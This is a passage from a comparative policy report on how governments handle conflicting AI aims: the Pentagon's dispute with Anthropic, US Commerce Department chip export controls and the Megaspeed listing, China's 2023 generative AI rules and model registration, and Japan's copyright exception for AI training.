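The courts checked the ban when no coordinating body in the government did. Seventeen days after Anthropic sued, Lin had suspended all three orders. The lawsuits forced the Pentagon to explain its reasoning, and under questioning it dropped its most alarming claim, that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. A White House committee could in principle have asked the same questions before the ban, but the White House was not neutral. Trump had imposed the ban on the other agencies himself, and in April his officials were discussing how to work with the company. Moving the decision closer to the president would not have helped, because the White House was contradicting itself.

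Courts are poorly placed to make policies coherent. They decide whether an agency acted lawfully, and a lawful decision can still obstruct another agency's aim. They also can't act unless somebody sues. Anthropic could afford two cases, but the Treasury and the other agencies that had lost Claude were defendants alongside the Pentagon, so nobody in court spoke for their interest in using it. The D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to the military. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during an active conflict, and left the harm to other agencies out of that comparison.

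The dispute is not settled under the test for a reduced conflict. The Pentagon and the civilian agencies may lawfully treat the same supplier in opposite ways. That division might work if it lasted, but either ruling could change on appeal. If the full D.C. Circuit adopts Henderson's reading, both designations will have been struck down, and the Pentagon will still be free not to buy Claude. A victory for the Pentagon would give every agency head broad power to exclude AI suppliers, because the 2018 law is not limited to the Defense Department.

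## United States: the Commerce Department's export, industry and AI testing jobs

The exclusion of Anthropic set one federal agency against others, but in chip policy the competing aims belong to a single agency. The Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced chips, helps American companies sell technology abroad, and tests the most powerful AI models, all under Howard Lutnick, secretary since February 2025. In 2026 the department reportedly held back curbs on suspected chip smuggling for months after President Trump had approved them, and the Treasury and the National Security Council eventually wrote the main rule themselves.

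### Three jobs under one secretary

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need an export licence. It also publishes the Entity List, which names foreign companies that suppliers need a licence to serve. Since October 2022 it has used these powers to limit the computing capacity that Chinese companies can get for training frontier models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

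Other Commerce offices help American firms find customers abroad. In July 2025 Trump ordered the department to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software. *Governance of AI* (Felt and Pan, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, describes restriction and promotion as complementary, because the government can deny chips to adversaries while spreading American AI among allies. The two aims conflict when the customer is in China, or when a customer in Singapore or Malaysia may be buying for someone in China.

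The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does Commerce's AI testing. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, within Commerce's standards agency. Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus on national security risks, such as cyber attacks and biological weapons, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Developers submit their models voluntarily. By October 2026 Commerce had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

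A finding that an American model is dangerous would hurt sales of a product that the rest of the department promotes. None of the reporting shows Lutnick softening a result, but he has used test results for promotion. When CAISI rated the Chinese company DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance and security in September 2025, he cited the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The rating may well be right, but a foreign government choosing between suppliers would still have reason to want a second opinion.

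CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and nobody gave a reason (Collins 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). A month earlier, Lutnick, who is also responsible for selling American technology, had cleared Anthropic's Mythos model for release to companies and agencies after a block. He said he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*).

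### Chip policy from January 2025 to November 2026

| Date | Decision | Aim that gained | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule limits chip exports worldwide | Restriction | Biden's Commerce Department |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China | Restriction | Trump administration |
| May 2025 | Commerce declines to enforce the diffusion rule | Sales | Trump's Commerce Department |
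| July–August 2025 | H20 sales may resume, with 15% of revenue going to the government | Sales | Trump |
| December 2025 | Nvidia may sell the stronger H200 to China, with 25% going to the government | Sales | Trump |
| May–November 2026 | Curbs on suspected smuggling wait | Sales | Commerce, by delay |
| 19 November 2026 | New rule covers remote use of chips | Restriction | Treasury and National Security Council |
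| 23 November 2026 | Megaspeed and six other companies join the Entity List | Restriction | Committee of several departments |

Biden's officials issued the diffusion rule a week before they left office. Under it, eighteen allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. China and other countries under an American arms embargo stayed shut out, and most other countries were capped at roughly 50,000 chips each until 2027. The rule also required licences to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful closed models. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier, after protests from industry and allies, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty in the meantime about which parts of the old rule still applied.

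Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, making it weak enough to comply with the 2023 export limits. In April 2025 the government required a licence even for this chip, and Nvidia wrote off several billion dollars of inventory. In July, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the company announced that the government would grant the licences. The chip had not changed since April, but trade talks had progressed, and Lutnick linked the decision to negotiations over China's exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

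Trump went further in December and allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25 per cent share for the government. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) describes this share as a tariff. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for these sales and began to judge each application separately. An outside laboratory had to test the chips before they left for China. Chinese buyers had to rule out military use and could receive at most half as many chips as American customers bought.

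The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it is much more powerful than the H20 by total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses. TPP multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800. Within eight months, the government had gone from restricting the H20 to permitting a chip with more than six times its TPP.

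### Whether to sell older chips to China

Nvidia argues that selling less powerful chips to China makes the United States safer. It reasons that if Chinese developers can buy American chips, they will write their software for them, and Chinese chipmakers will lose the customers they need to improve. China would then stay dependent on a supplier that Washington controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick of this, according to Caputo and Curi. He made the same case to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, arguing that older generations of American chips should compete abroad where the government permits it. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Senator Katie Britt, a Republican, called this "totally unacceptable".

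Opponents of the sales argue that advanced chips are the main thing China lacks, so each sale gives away part of the American lead. At the same hearing Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the Chinese military could turn American technology against the United States. In his opening statement, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said he wanted the door to China "slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

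America's lead in AI matters for safety as well as for military strength. If American developers are a year ahead, the government could take three months to test each new model and they would still be nine months ahead. If chip sales cut the lead to two months, the same test would put them a month behind, and officials would come under pressure to skip it. This assumes that the government would use the lead for testing, which no American law currently requires.

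Whether the United States should sell AI chips to China depends largely on how many chips Chinese factories can make. If they can't meet domestic demand, Huawei will sell everything it produces whether or not Nvidia is in the market, so American sales add to China's computing capacity without taking customers from its chipmakers. The argument that sales keep China dependent on American chips would become stronger once Chinese supply caught up, but it also requires Beijing's cooperation. Beijing didn't cooperate in 2025, when Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 soon after Washington had allowed its export. The case against selling looks stronger on the evidence so far, though a ban helps only if the chips don't reach China by other routes.

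### Curbs that the president approved

One suspected route for diverting Nvidia chips ran through Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and denies wrongdoing. Caputo and Curi, citing six high-level sources, report that in May, in August and on 5 November 2026 Trump approved action against suspected diversion. Each time, Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, resisted pressure to go ahead.

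Before the November decision, Lutnick met the Treasury, defence and state secretaries and the US trade representative in the Situation Room. Everyone else wanted the controls. They went to the Oval Office, where Lutnick warned of a trade war with China, and Trump sided with the others. Lutnick then offered to develop some options and come back, but six days later nothing had happened.

Most of this comes from unnamed people who seem to have been on the other side of the argument, and Commerce denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick. One official told Caputo and Curi that Lutnick had earlier met Trump alone to change his mind, so Trump may have caused some of the delay. But Bessent said on television that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the trade representative had for months favoured listing Megaspeed, and that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz,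 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

His remark describes a weakness in an existing coordination mechanism. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury departments decides by majority vote whether to add a company to the Entity List. Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the result. It is unclear whether the committee voted on Megaspeed before November. If it did not, a majority that wanted to list the company had no obvious way to do so while Commerce held back.

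### The November rules and the December hearing

The delay ended after the press reported Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of Chinese connections. On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on remote access to chips. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Departments rarely disclaim their own regulations, so the wording supports the account that others had to bypass the Commerce Department.

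The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, with linked data centres counted together. Exporters also need licences to supply Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned customers. Exports to all five would have needed licences under the diffusion rule, which Commerce had dropped. The new rule tightened the limits on chips but formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

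Four days later Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Commerce cited a significant risk of diversion but did not assert in its notice that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

At the December hearing, Huang publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no-sell" list in June 2025, 17 months before the government acted. Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules but could not control what happened after it sold chips to computer makers, whose machines go to data centres and cloud providers. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing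 by Huang or Nvidia.

The testimony makes Commerce's delay harder to defend, because even a government that wants to sell older chips openly has no reason to tolerate secret sales of newer ones. It does not settle the argument over sales, since supporters can say that smuggling shows how badly bans work, and opponents can say that nobody enforced the ban properly. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Former Commerce officials have alleged that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department*.

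### Commerce and the White House science office

A separate rivalry became public in early September 2026, when the United States hosted a G20 innovation meeting in North Carolina. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* described Commerce and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led by Michael Kratsios, as competing for influence over AI policy. Commerce had the legal powers, through BIS and CAISI. One source dismissed the science office as a shop of "thinkers". A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news", and Kratsios told reporters that they were "one team".

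The examples in the story are fairly minor. Kratsios brought up data centres despite a plan to avoid the subject, and sources disagreed about whether better coordination would have got Elon Musk to attend the meeting in person. Neither office blocked the other's policy, so this looks more like a struggle over who leads than a conflict between stated aims. The unsettled decisions were more serious. The administration had not agreed on a replacement for the diffusion rule or on a proposed AI regulatory body, and it had not published its finished framework for reviewing some frontier models before release.

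Until that autumn, Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, had coordinated much of this work. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that she directed the various departments on AI for eight months. Her departure left a gap, much as the vacant coordinator's post did in France.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force led by the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Trump wants it to consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies,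 among others (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

The group's only known power is to make recommendations. Neither the announcement nor the early reporting indicates that it can issue a rule, take over a licence decision or overrule a secretary. Its members also disagree on the issue it is meant to resolve. Curi reports that Bessent encourages some oversight of frontier models, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael are wary of it. Scott Kupor, a co-chair who runs the federal personnel office, suggested that the group might end up dividing AI regulation among agencies.

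The task force had published no settlement of these disputes by early December, two months before its deadline. The chip rule, the most important decision of its first weeks, came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, and BIS's release did not mention the task force. Clayton, however, had taken part in the earlier argument as intelligence director. He was among the officials who pressed Lutnick to act after May, and he had no more success than the others.

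### Did one secretary reduce the conflict?

Trump decided on the H20 and the H200, and could have done so whichever department issued the licences, so Lutnick's combination of jobs does not explain the largest reversals. The combination mattered more for Megaspeed. Lutnick worried about trade with China and also controlled the paperwork for restricting it, so he could simply wait instead of having to win the argument in Cabinet. The public saw no decision for about six months, and learned of the dispute through leaks and a scandal about something else.

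Britain's technology department could likewise put off choosing between safety and investment without outsiders seeing the argument. Commerce, however, seems to have chosen sales, although the president's stated position was the opposite. That hid the conflict from the public but not from the other departments, which objected throughout.

Moving BIS out of Commerce might have exposed the disagreement sooner, but it would not necessarily have settled it, since the Pentagon and the civilian agencies are separate and still contradicted each other over Anthropic. A smaller change would be to set a deadline for publishing what the committee or the president has approved, because Commerce's control of that last step made the delay possible.

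The November rule gives exporters a single policy on remote access and keeps both aims, so it meets two of the conditions for a reduced conflict. It is uncertain whether the rule will last, because it is open for comment until 19 January 2027 and the government's 2025 position on the H20 held for only three months. The rule also does not decide whether China should be able to buy older chips.

The testing job has not received similar scrutiny. Other departments noticed that the chip rules were missing because they wanted those rules, but no department has the same stake in whether CAISI's findings reach the public or stop a release. Until the government publishes its framework for reviewing models, outsiders can't tell whether a secretary is allowed to clear a model that the testers think is unsafe.

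## China: content control and industrial policy in the 2023 generative AI rules

In Washington, the Commerce Department could delay curbs on chip smuggling because it controlled the last step before publication. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, was in a similarly strong position in April 2023, when it alone drafted the country's rules on generative AI. Its draft set standards that no chatbot could meet. Three months later, it and six other agencies issued a much milder text, which is still in force. This came closer to a real settlement than the British and American disputes did, but it settled a conflict between political control and industrial growth and did much less to prevent accidents or misuse.

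### The regulator and its draft

*The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) traces the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) to an office in the Communist Party's propaganda department. The CAC is both a party organ and a government agency, and it takes its authority from a commission that President Xi Jinping chairs. Its first task was to control online information and oversee cybersecurity, which led it to regulate AI. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) shows that the CAC's first two AI rules began with worries about online content. The news app Toutiao was using algorithms to choose stories when the party wanted to make those choices itself, and face-swap videos had drawn attention to deepfakes.

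The CAC finished its deepfake rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Officials decided that the rules didn't suit a chatbot, since text is harder to label than a fake video. By February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms, and on 11 April the CAC published its draft rules on generative AI. But since 2017 the government had also wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Chinese companies were already behind.

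### The draft and the final text compared

The table compares the draft *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), with AGORA's English text of the final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | CAC draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
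| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve those qualities |
| Accuracy of output | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures, suited to the service, to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Liability for output | The provider is responsible as the producer of the content | The provider is responsible as a producer of online information content |
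| Unlawful output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Warnings, suspension or termination of the service, and a fine of 10,000–100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension, with no fine |
| Systems not offered to the public | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
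| Security assessment | Every public service | Public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people |

The accuracy rule changed the most. Developers train language models on text from millions of websites, far more than anyone could check, and the models sometimes produce fluent but false sentences. Under the draft rule, a provider whose chatbot invented a court case would have broken the rule, however careful the provider had been. The final rule instead requires providers to take effective measures to prevent such errors. Zhang describes this as a move towards a standard based on negligence.

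Liability barely changed between the draft and final rules. Providers are still responsible for what their models generate, including when other companies use the models through an API. The CAC dropped its demand that providers guarantee truthful output, but both versions require them to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism.

Dropping the fine mattered less than it might appear. The maximum was about $14,000, which is trivial for a large technology company, and providers can still be fined under the cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. The final text also still allows regulators to suspend the service, which is a much more serious threat.

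Zhang considers the exemption extremely important because it excludes companies, universities and laboratories that build or use generative AI without offering it to the public. But the draft may never have covered them. Its English translation applies to research and development as well as public services, while the Chinese sentence can also be read as covering only people who develop or use such products to serve the public. On that reading, the exemption clarified the scope of the rules without changing it, which would still have helped a hospital that wanted to test a model on its own files.

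The compromise between the regulator and the industry also removed a protection for ordinary users, who had no ministry to represent them. Zhang notes that the final text dropped the draft's ban on profiling users from what they type.

The draft's accuracy rule would have scored −3 on Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck's scale against the aim of building public chatbots, if officials had enforced it as written. The final text scores about −1, because it adds cost and delay but leaves a lawful way to launch.

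### Why the rules softened

Sheehan (2023) argues in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that Xi sets the general direction on AI but has not micromanaged the rules. That leaves room for scholars, companies, journalists and mid-level officials to shape them, and in spring 2023 many of these people were pushing in the same direction.

The weak economy was a strong argument for loosening the draft rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, growth had fallen to 3.1 per cent in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, and American chip controls seemed to threaten the whole industry. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes to the draft. Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users in March, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The law scholar Zhang Linghan argued in the title of an article that failing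 to develop was the greatest threat to security.

Angela Huyue Zhang points to three other agencies that favoured growth, namely the science ministry, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy. She thinks the final text appears to be a compromise after intense negotiations between these agencies and the CAC. This is an inference, because no public record of the talks exists, but the text supports it. The final version cites a law on scientific progress, which the science ministry oversees, as one of its legal bases. It also has new articles that encourage domestic chips, shared computing power and public training data, which an internet censor would have little reason to raise.

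Still, the evidence does not show how much each group contributed, because companies, scholars and economic ministries wanted similar changes at the same time. The CAC may also have decided that it could relax the rules. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that officials came to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media, because a chatbot's forbidden answer about Taiwan reaches one person, while a viral post reaches millions. If so, part of the conflict disappeared because the CAC had overestimated how strict the rules had to be to control content.

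### Seven agencies, one text

Seven agencies co-issued the Interim Measures on 10 July 2023: the CAC, the NDRC, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. In co-issuance, a common practice in Chinese government, one agency writes a draft, others negotiate changes, and all publish the result as their own rule.

Co-issuance helps prevent conflict because each agency that signs is bound by the same text. The industry ministry cannot easily tell companies that the content rules don't matter, and the CAC cannot easily go back to demanding guaranteed truth, since six other agencies signed a weaker standard. Sheehan adds that co-signatories give the CAC support within the bureaucracy and more people to enforce the rule. Companies also benefit because they can show the same document to the police and the broadcasting regulator.

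An agency that signed the Interim Measures can still write rules for its own sector. Under the Measures, departments are to manage generative AI within their existing duties and write guidelines for particular types of service. Separate state rules on news, publishing, film and art take precedence where they exist. In practice, a signatory gives up the option of issuing a rival general rule, and a sector rule that contradicted the joint text would be hard to defend.

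The seven agencies that had to sign the rules could amend the text, which may have helped them avoid negative coordination, in which ministries only block. Scharpf and Mohr's formula would have given the text one chance in 64 of being adopted, but it assumes that agencies can only accept or reject a proposal. The agencies probably also had more to gain from a rule than from a stalemate. Without a rule, the CAC could keep blocking chatbots under its general powers, and companies had no clear way to launch theirs. A ministry that wanted a Chinese rival to ChatGPT therefore needed the text almost as much as the CAC did. In Britain, by contrast, both sides of the copyright dispute could accept having no new law.

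Co-issuance alone cannot explain the softening, because the CAC had used it before. Sheehan records that the CAC alone drafted the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, then issued them with three other agencies, and did the same with the 2022 deepfake rules and two others. The 2023 rules were new in the number of agencies that issued them and in including the NDRC, which was listed second. The Carnegie Endowment says signature order is a measure of influence in China and affects budgets and careers.

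The NDRC has since tried to make this kind of check routine by promoting reviews of a proposed rule's economic effects, including its effect on business confidence, before the government adopts it. Such a review could catch a harmful rule earlier than co-issuance does, before companies read an alarming draft. But it covers only economic effects, so another body would have to sponsor an equivalent review of whether an industrial policy makes AI less safe.

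### Registration before release

The CAC kept its control over which chatbots reach the public. A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. The filing describes the system's training method and data, and includes the developer's own security report. CAC teams have also audited models, with a strong focus on their answers to politically sensitive questions. Zhang regards the assessment as a licence and calls China the first country to require one before such services launch.

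In August 2023, just before the rules took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot-style apps from its Chinese store. After that, the number of approved services grew quickly.

| Period | Services that completed national filing |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 |
| 2024 | 238 |
| 2025 | 446 |
| January–October 2026 | 497 |
| Total by 31 October 2026 | 1,245 |

The 2025 figure comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The total comes from the CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). According to the notice, 955 apps and functions had also registered through a lighter procedure. A company that builds its product on a model already on the national list only has to register with the local internet office and display which model it uses.

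These figures suggest that registration has not stifled the industry, but they do not show how many applicants failed, gave up or waited for months. China Daily's *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (2026) reports 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, about two and a half times as many as a year earlier. Registration may have had little to do with this growth, since ChatGPT and other foreign services were unavailable and DeepSeek had released a strong and cheap Chinese model in January 2025.

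The political limits still make development harder. Zhang explains that Chinese training text is scarce, so companies use foreign data, and uncensored data makes it harder to train a model to avoid forbidden answers. The limits can also affect sales abroad, which are part of China's industrial aim. The Jamestown Foundation reports that some foreign companies tried to remove pro-party bias from a DeepSeek model and did not always succeed. Foreign customers might reasonably choose another supplier for that reason.

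### Labels, and rules for AI companions

The CAC used the same mechanism in March 2025, when it issued rules on labelling AI-generated content with the industry and public security ministries and the broadcasting regulator. Since September 2025, providers have had to attach a visible or audible notice to AI-generated content and embed a second label in the file's metadata, where software can find it. The rules replaced a mix of duties with one standard. Several of the agencies could otherwise have written separate rules, since fake videos matter to the police and broadcasters as well as to the CAC.

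The NDRC was not among the four. Signing the 2023 rules therefore did not give it a veto over every AI rule, and the choice of signatories seems to depend on the subject. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, which simulate human personalities and maintain emotional relationships with their users. The University of Cologne describes these as the first national rules dedicated to AI companions, and says that Chinese regulators now treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. By October one companion service had completed national filing.

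### The general law and "AI Plus" in 2026

In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would start preparing a general AI law. As the pressure for growth increased, the government put the law off and kept amending its narrower rules. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 calls for faster work on a comprehensive law for the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature's plan is more cautious. It calls for the relevant bodies to research and draft such a law but sets no date for any debate, according to *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (法治日报 [Legal Daily], 2026).

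The NDRC, China's economic planner, now publicly promotes the national AI law. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported that it promised at a July press conference to speed up the law. An NDRC official spoke at another briefing in November, and *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), from the business news site Caixin (财新网), covered that briefing and noted that China still had no unified national AI law. It may matter that the NDRC, rather than the CAC, is promoting the law, because whoever leads the drafting decides which problems the first version addresses.

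Adoption policy has moved faster. "AI Plus" is the government's campaign to put AI into factories, hospitals, schools and public offices. In mid-2025 the Carnegie Endowment still described it as a rallying cry that gave ministries no specific duties. That August the State Council published a plan that aimed for more than 70 per cent use of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The plan assigned the NDRC to coordinate the work.

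Local governments have followed with plans and money. Shanghai's 2026 scheme offers vouchers that help companies pay for computing power, training data and the use of other firms' models (上海市经济信息化委, *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知*, 2026). 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a legal digest for February 2026, lists new AI Plus plans from Heilongjiang and Hainan. It also lists a CAC campaign that month against false information that people had posted without AI labels.

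The two policies fit together reasonably well. A Shanghai company can spend a voucher on a registered model and use it internally without any filing. If it then offers a public app, it has to complete only the local procedure.

The 2023 settlement does well on the test for a reduced conflict. The agencies follow one text, the government has kept both its political limits and its industrial aim, and the rule has lasted more than three years despite its interim status. The Carnegie Endowment cautions that Chinese leaders have tended to tighten control when they felt confident about technology and the economy. DeepSeek's success restored their confidence in technology, but the economy stayed weak, so the Interim Measures have not yet been tested during a boom. Some controls still tightened in 2025, including limits on travel by leading researchers.

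### Political content, accidents and misuse

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials have used it for concerns ranging from forbidden opinions to the loss of human control over AI. A rule that protects the party from criticism does not necessarily prevent serious harm.

The Interim Measures control political content extensively. Controlling it is the first duty they list, and whether a service needs an assessment depends on its influence on the public. A chatbot for discussing the news would need one, but a model that could help design a pathogen would not if its developer kept it for internal use. The exemption for internal use helped the industry, but it is also the largest safety gap in the rules.

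The rules offer some protection against misuse. Providers must stop illegal output, act against users who break the law and explain their training data to inspectors on request. Labels can help people recognise a fake video of a relative asking for money, although a determined fraudster will try to remove them. The companion rules address a harm to users that has little to do with politics.

The Interim Measures do least about accidents with very capable systems. They call for stable service and more reliable output but do not require tests for dangerous capabilities or for a model's ability to escape control. Zhang concluded that the rules offered the public little protection and warned that lenient regulation could lead to accidents and even disasters. Preventing such accidents was not the main job of any of the seven agencies, so none had a strong reason to insist on rules to prevent them.

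Concern about these risks has grown outside the co-issued rules. In July 2024 the party's leadership called for a system of AI safety supervision. Sixteen Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough, and a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes launched in February 2025 with apparent government support. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, found that AI safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

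Content control has arguably helped safety indirectly. China now has a compulsory check before release, a register of models, and officials with several years' experience of questioning developers. Britain and the United States still rely on companies to submit their models voluntarily. Sheehan reports that CAC officials understood little of the technical detail when they first met AI companies, and that they needed such meetings to learn it. A future law could add tests for cyber attacks or biological weapons to the pre-release check.

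That would require examiners with other expertise as well as a new question on the form, because the people who now examine the models specialise in assessing political answers. The law would also have to cover models before their developers offer them to the public, and the companies that gained the 2023 exemption would have good reason to resist this change.

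## Japan and South Korea: culture ministries and AI training data

Japan and South Korea have both debated whether AI developers may copy protected works without permission, and in both countries the culture ministry administers copyright law. Japan's parliament settled most of the question in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. South Korea's presidential AI committee took it up in December 2025 and wanted a revised law by the middle of 2026. By early December 2026, South Korea still had no exception for AI training, and its culture ministry was building a market for licences instead.

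### Japan's exception of 2018

Japan has no general fair use doctrine (Aoki 2024, *General understanding on AI and copyright in Japan*), so parliament has to list the permitted uses, and courts have less room to adapt the law to new technology. The exception for computer analysis dates from 2009 (Ueno, *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*). In 2018 parliament replaced it with a broader one, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act.

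Article 30-4 lets anyone use a work, as far as necessary, for a purpose other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings it expresses. It therefore covers a developer who copies a novel along with a million other texts so that software can calculate which words tend to follow which, but not someone who copies the novel to read it. The article also covers commercial projects and does not limit the type of use, according to the Japanese patent attorneys' association (JPAA, *Copyright infringement by AI products Eligibility of AI products as works*, 2025). Developers need not pay, and copyright owners have no general right to opt out.

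The exception does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the nature and purpose of the work and the circumstances of its use. Parliament did not define "unreasonably", which mattered little while search engine operators were the typical users.

Few people seem to have objected at the time. *Japan's Text and Data Mining (TDM) Copyright Exception for AI Training* (Stephens, 2024) reports that the amendment drew little attention until generative AI made it important. According to a note republished by the Chinese firm Kangxin, lawmakers had internet search and similar services in mind. The source is second-hand, but the claim is plausible. Illustrators had much less to fear in 2018 than in 2023, because a search engine sends readers to a work, while an image generator can take an illustrator's commissions.

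### The culture agency's interpretation of 2024

By 2023 people were worried that it was unclear how copyright law applied to generative AI. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, part of the education and culture ministry, decided not to wait for court rulings. Its expert council began work in July 2023 (Japan Copyright Office, *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*) and published the "General Understanding on AI and Copyright" on 15 March 2024. The subcommittee responsible consists of law scholars, lawyers, judges and other copyright experts (Copyright Agency, *Japan Copyright Office on AI and Copyright*, 2024). It may have finished because these experts, unlike the negotiators of Britain's failed code, only had to agree on what an existing law meant.

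The document does not bind courts, but it shows developers where the agency thinks the exception ends. The table is based partly on a summary of the agency's material by AXIES, an association of Japanese universities.

| What the developer does | Agency's view of Article 30-4 |
|---|---|
| Trains a general model on works from the web | Generally covered |
| Trains a model further on chosen works so that it produces similar ones | Not covered |
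| Trains on one creator's works to generate that creator's own expression | Not covered |
| Feeds works into a system that looks them up and generates something similar | Not covered |
| Copies, without permission, a database that its owner sells for AI training | Not covered |
| Copies a work whose owner has merely objected | The objection alone does not remove the exception |

The database rule helps owners get paid. For example, a newspaper that sells its archive for AI training can stop a developer from taking it without paying. The rule helps freelance illustrators much less. In July 2024 the agency followed up with a checklist, which K&L Gates' *Japanese government published checklist and guidance related to AI and copyrights* describes.

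Commercial benefit does not in itself disqualify a developer from Japan's exception. A developer loses the exception when it trains a model to reproduce particular works or undercuts a market that the owner has already set up. People outside Japan have described the rule as both looser and stricter than it is. Stephens wrote partly to correct the belief that Japan had sacrificed its rightsholders to win the AI race. Salivio (2026), in *South Korea AI copyright plan sparks creator backlash*, reports that some critics in the Korean debate claimed the exception does not apply when the user benefits commercially.

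### The AI Promotion Act and the dispute over anime

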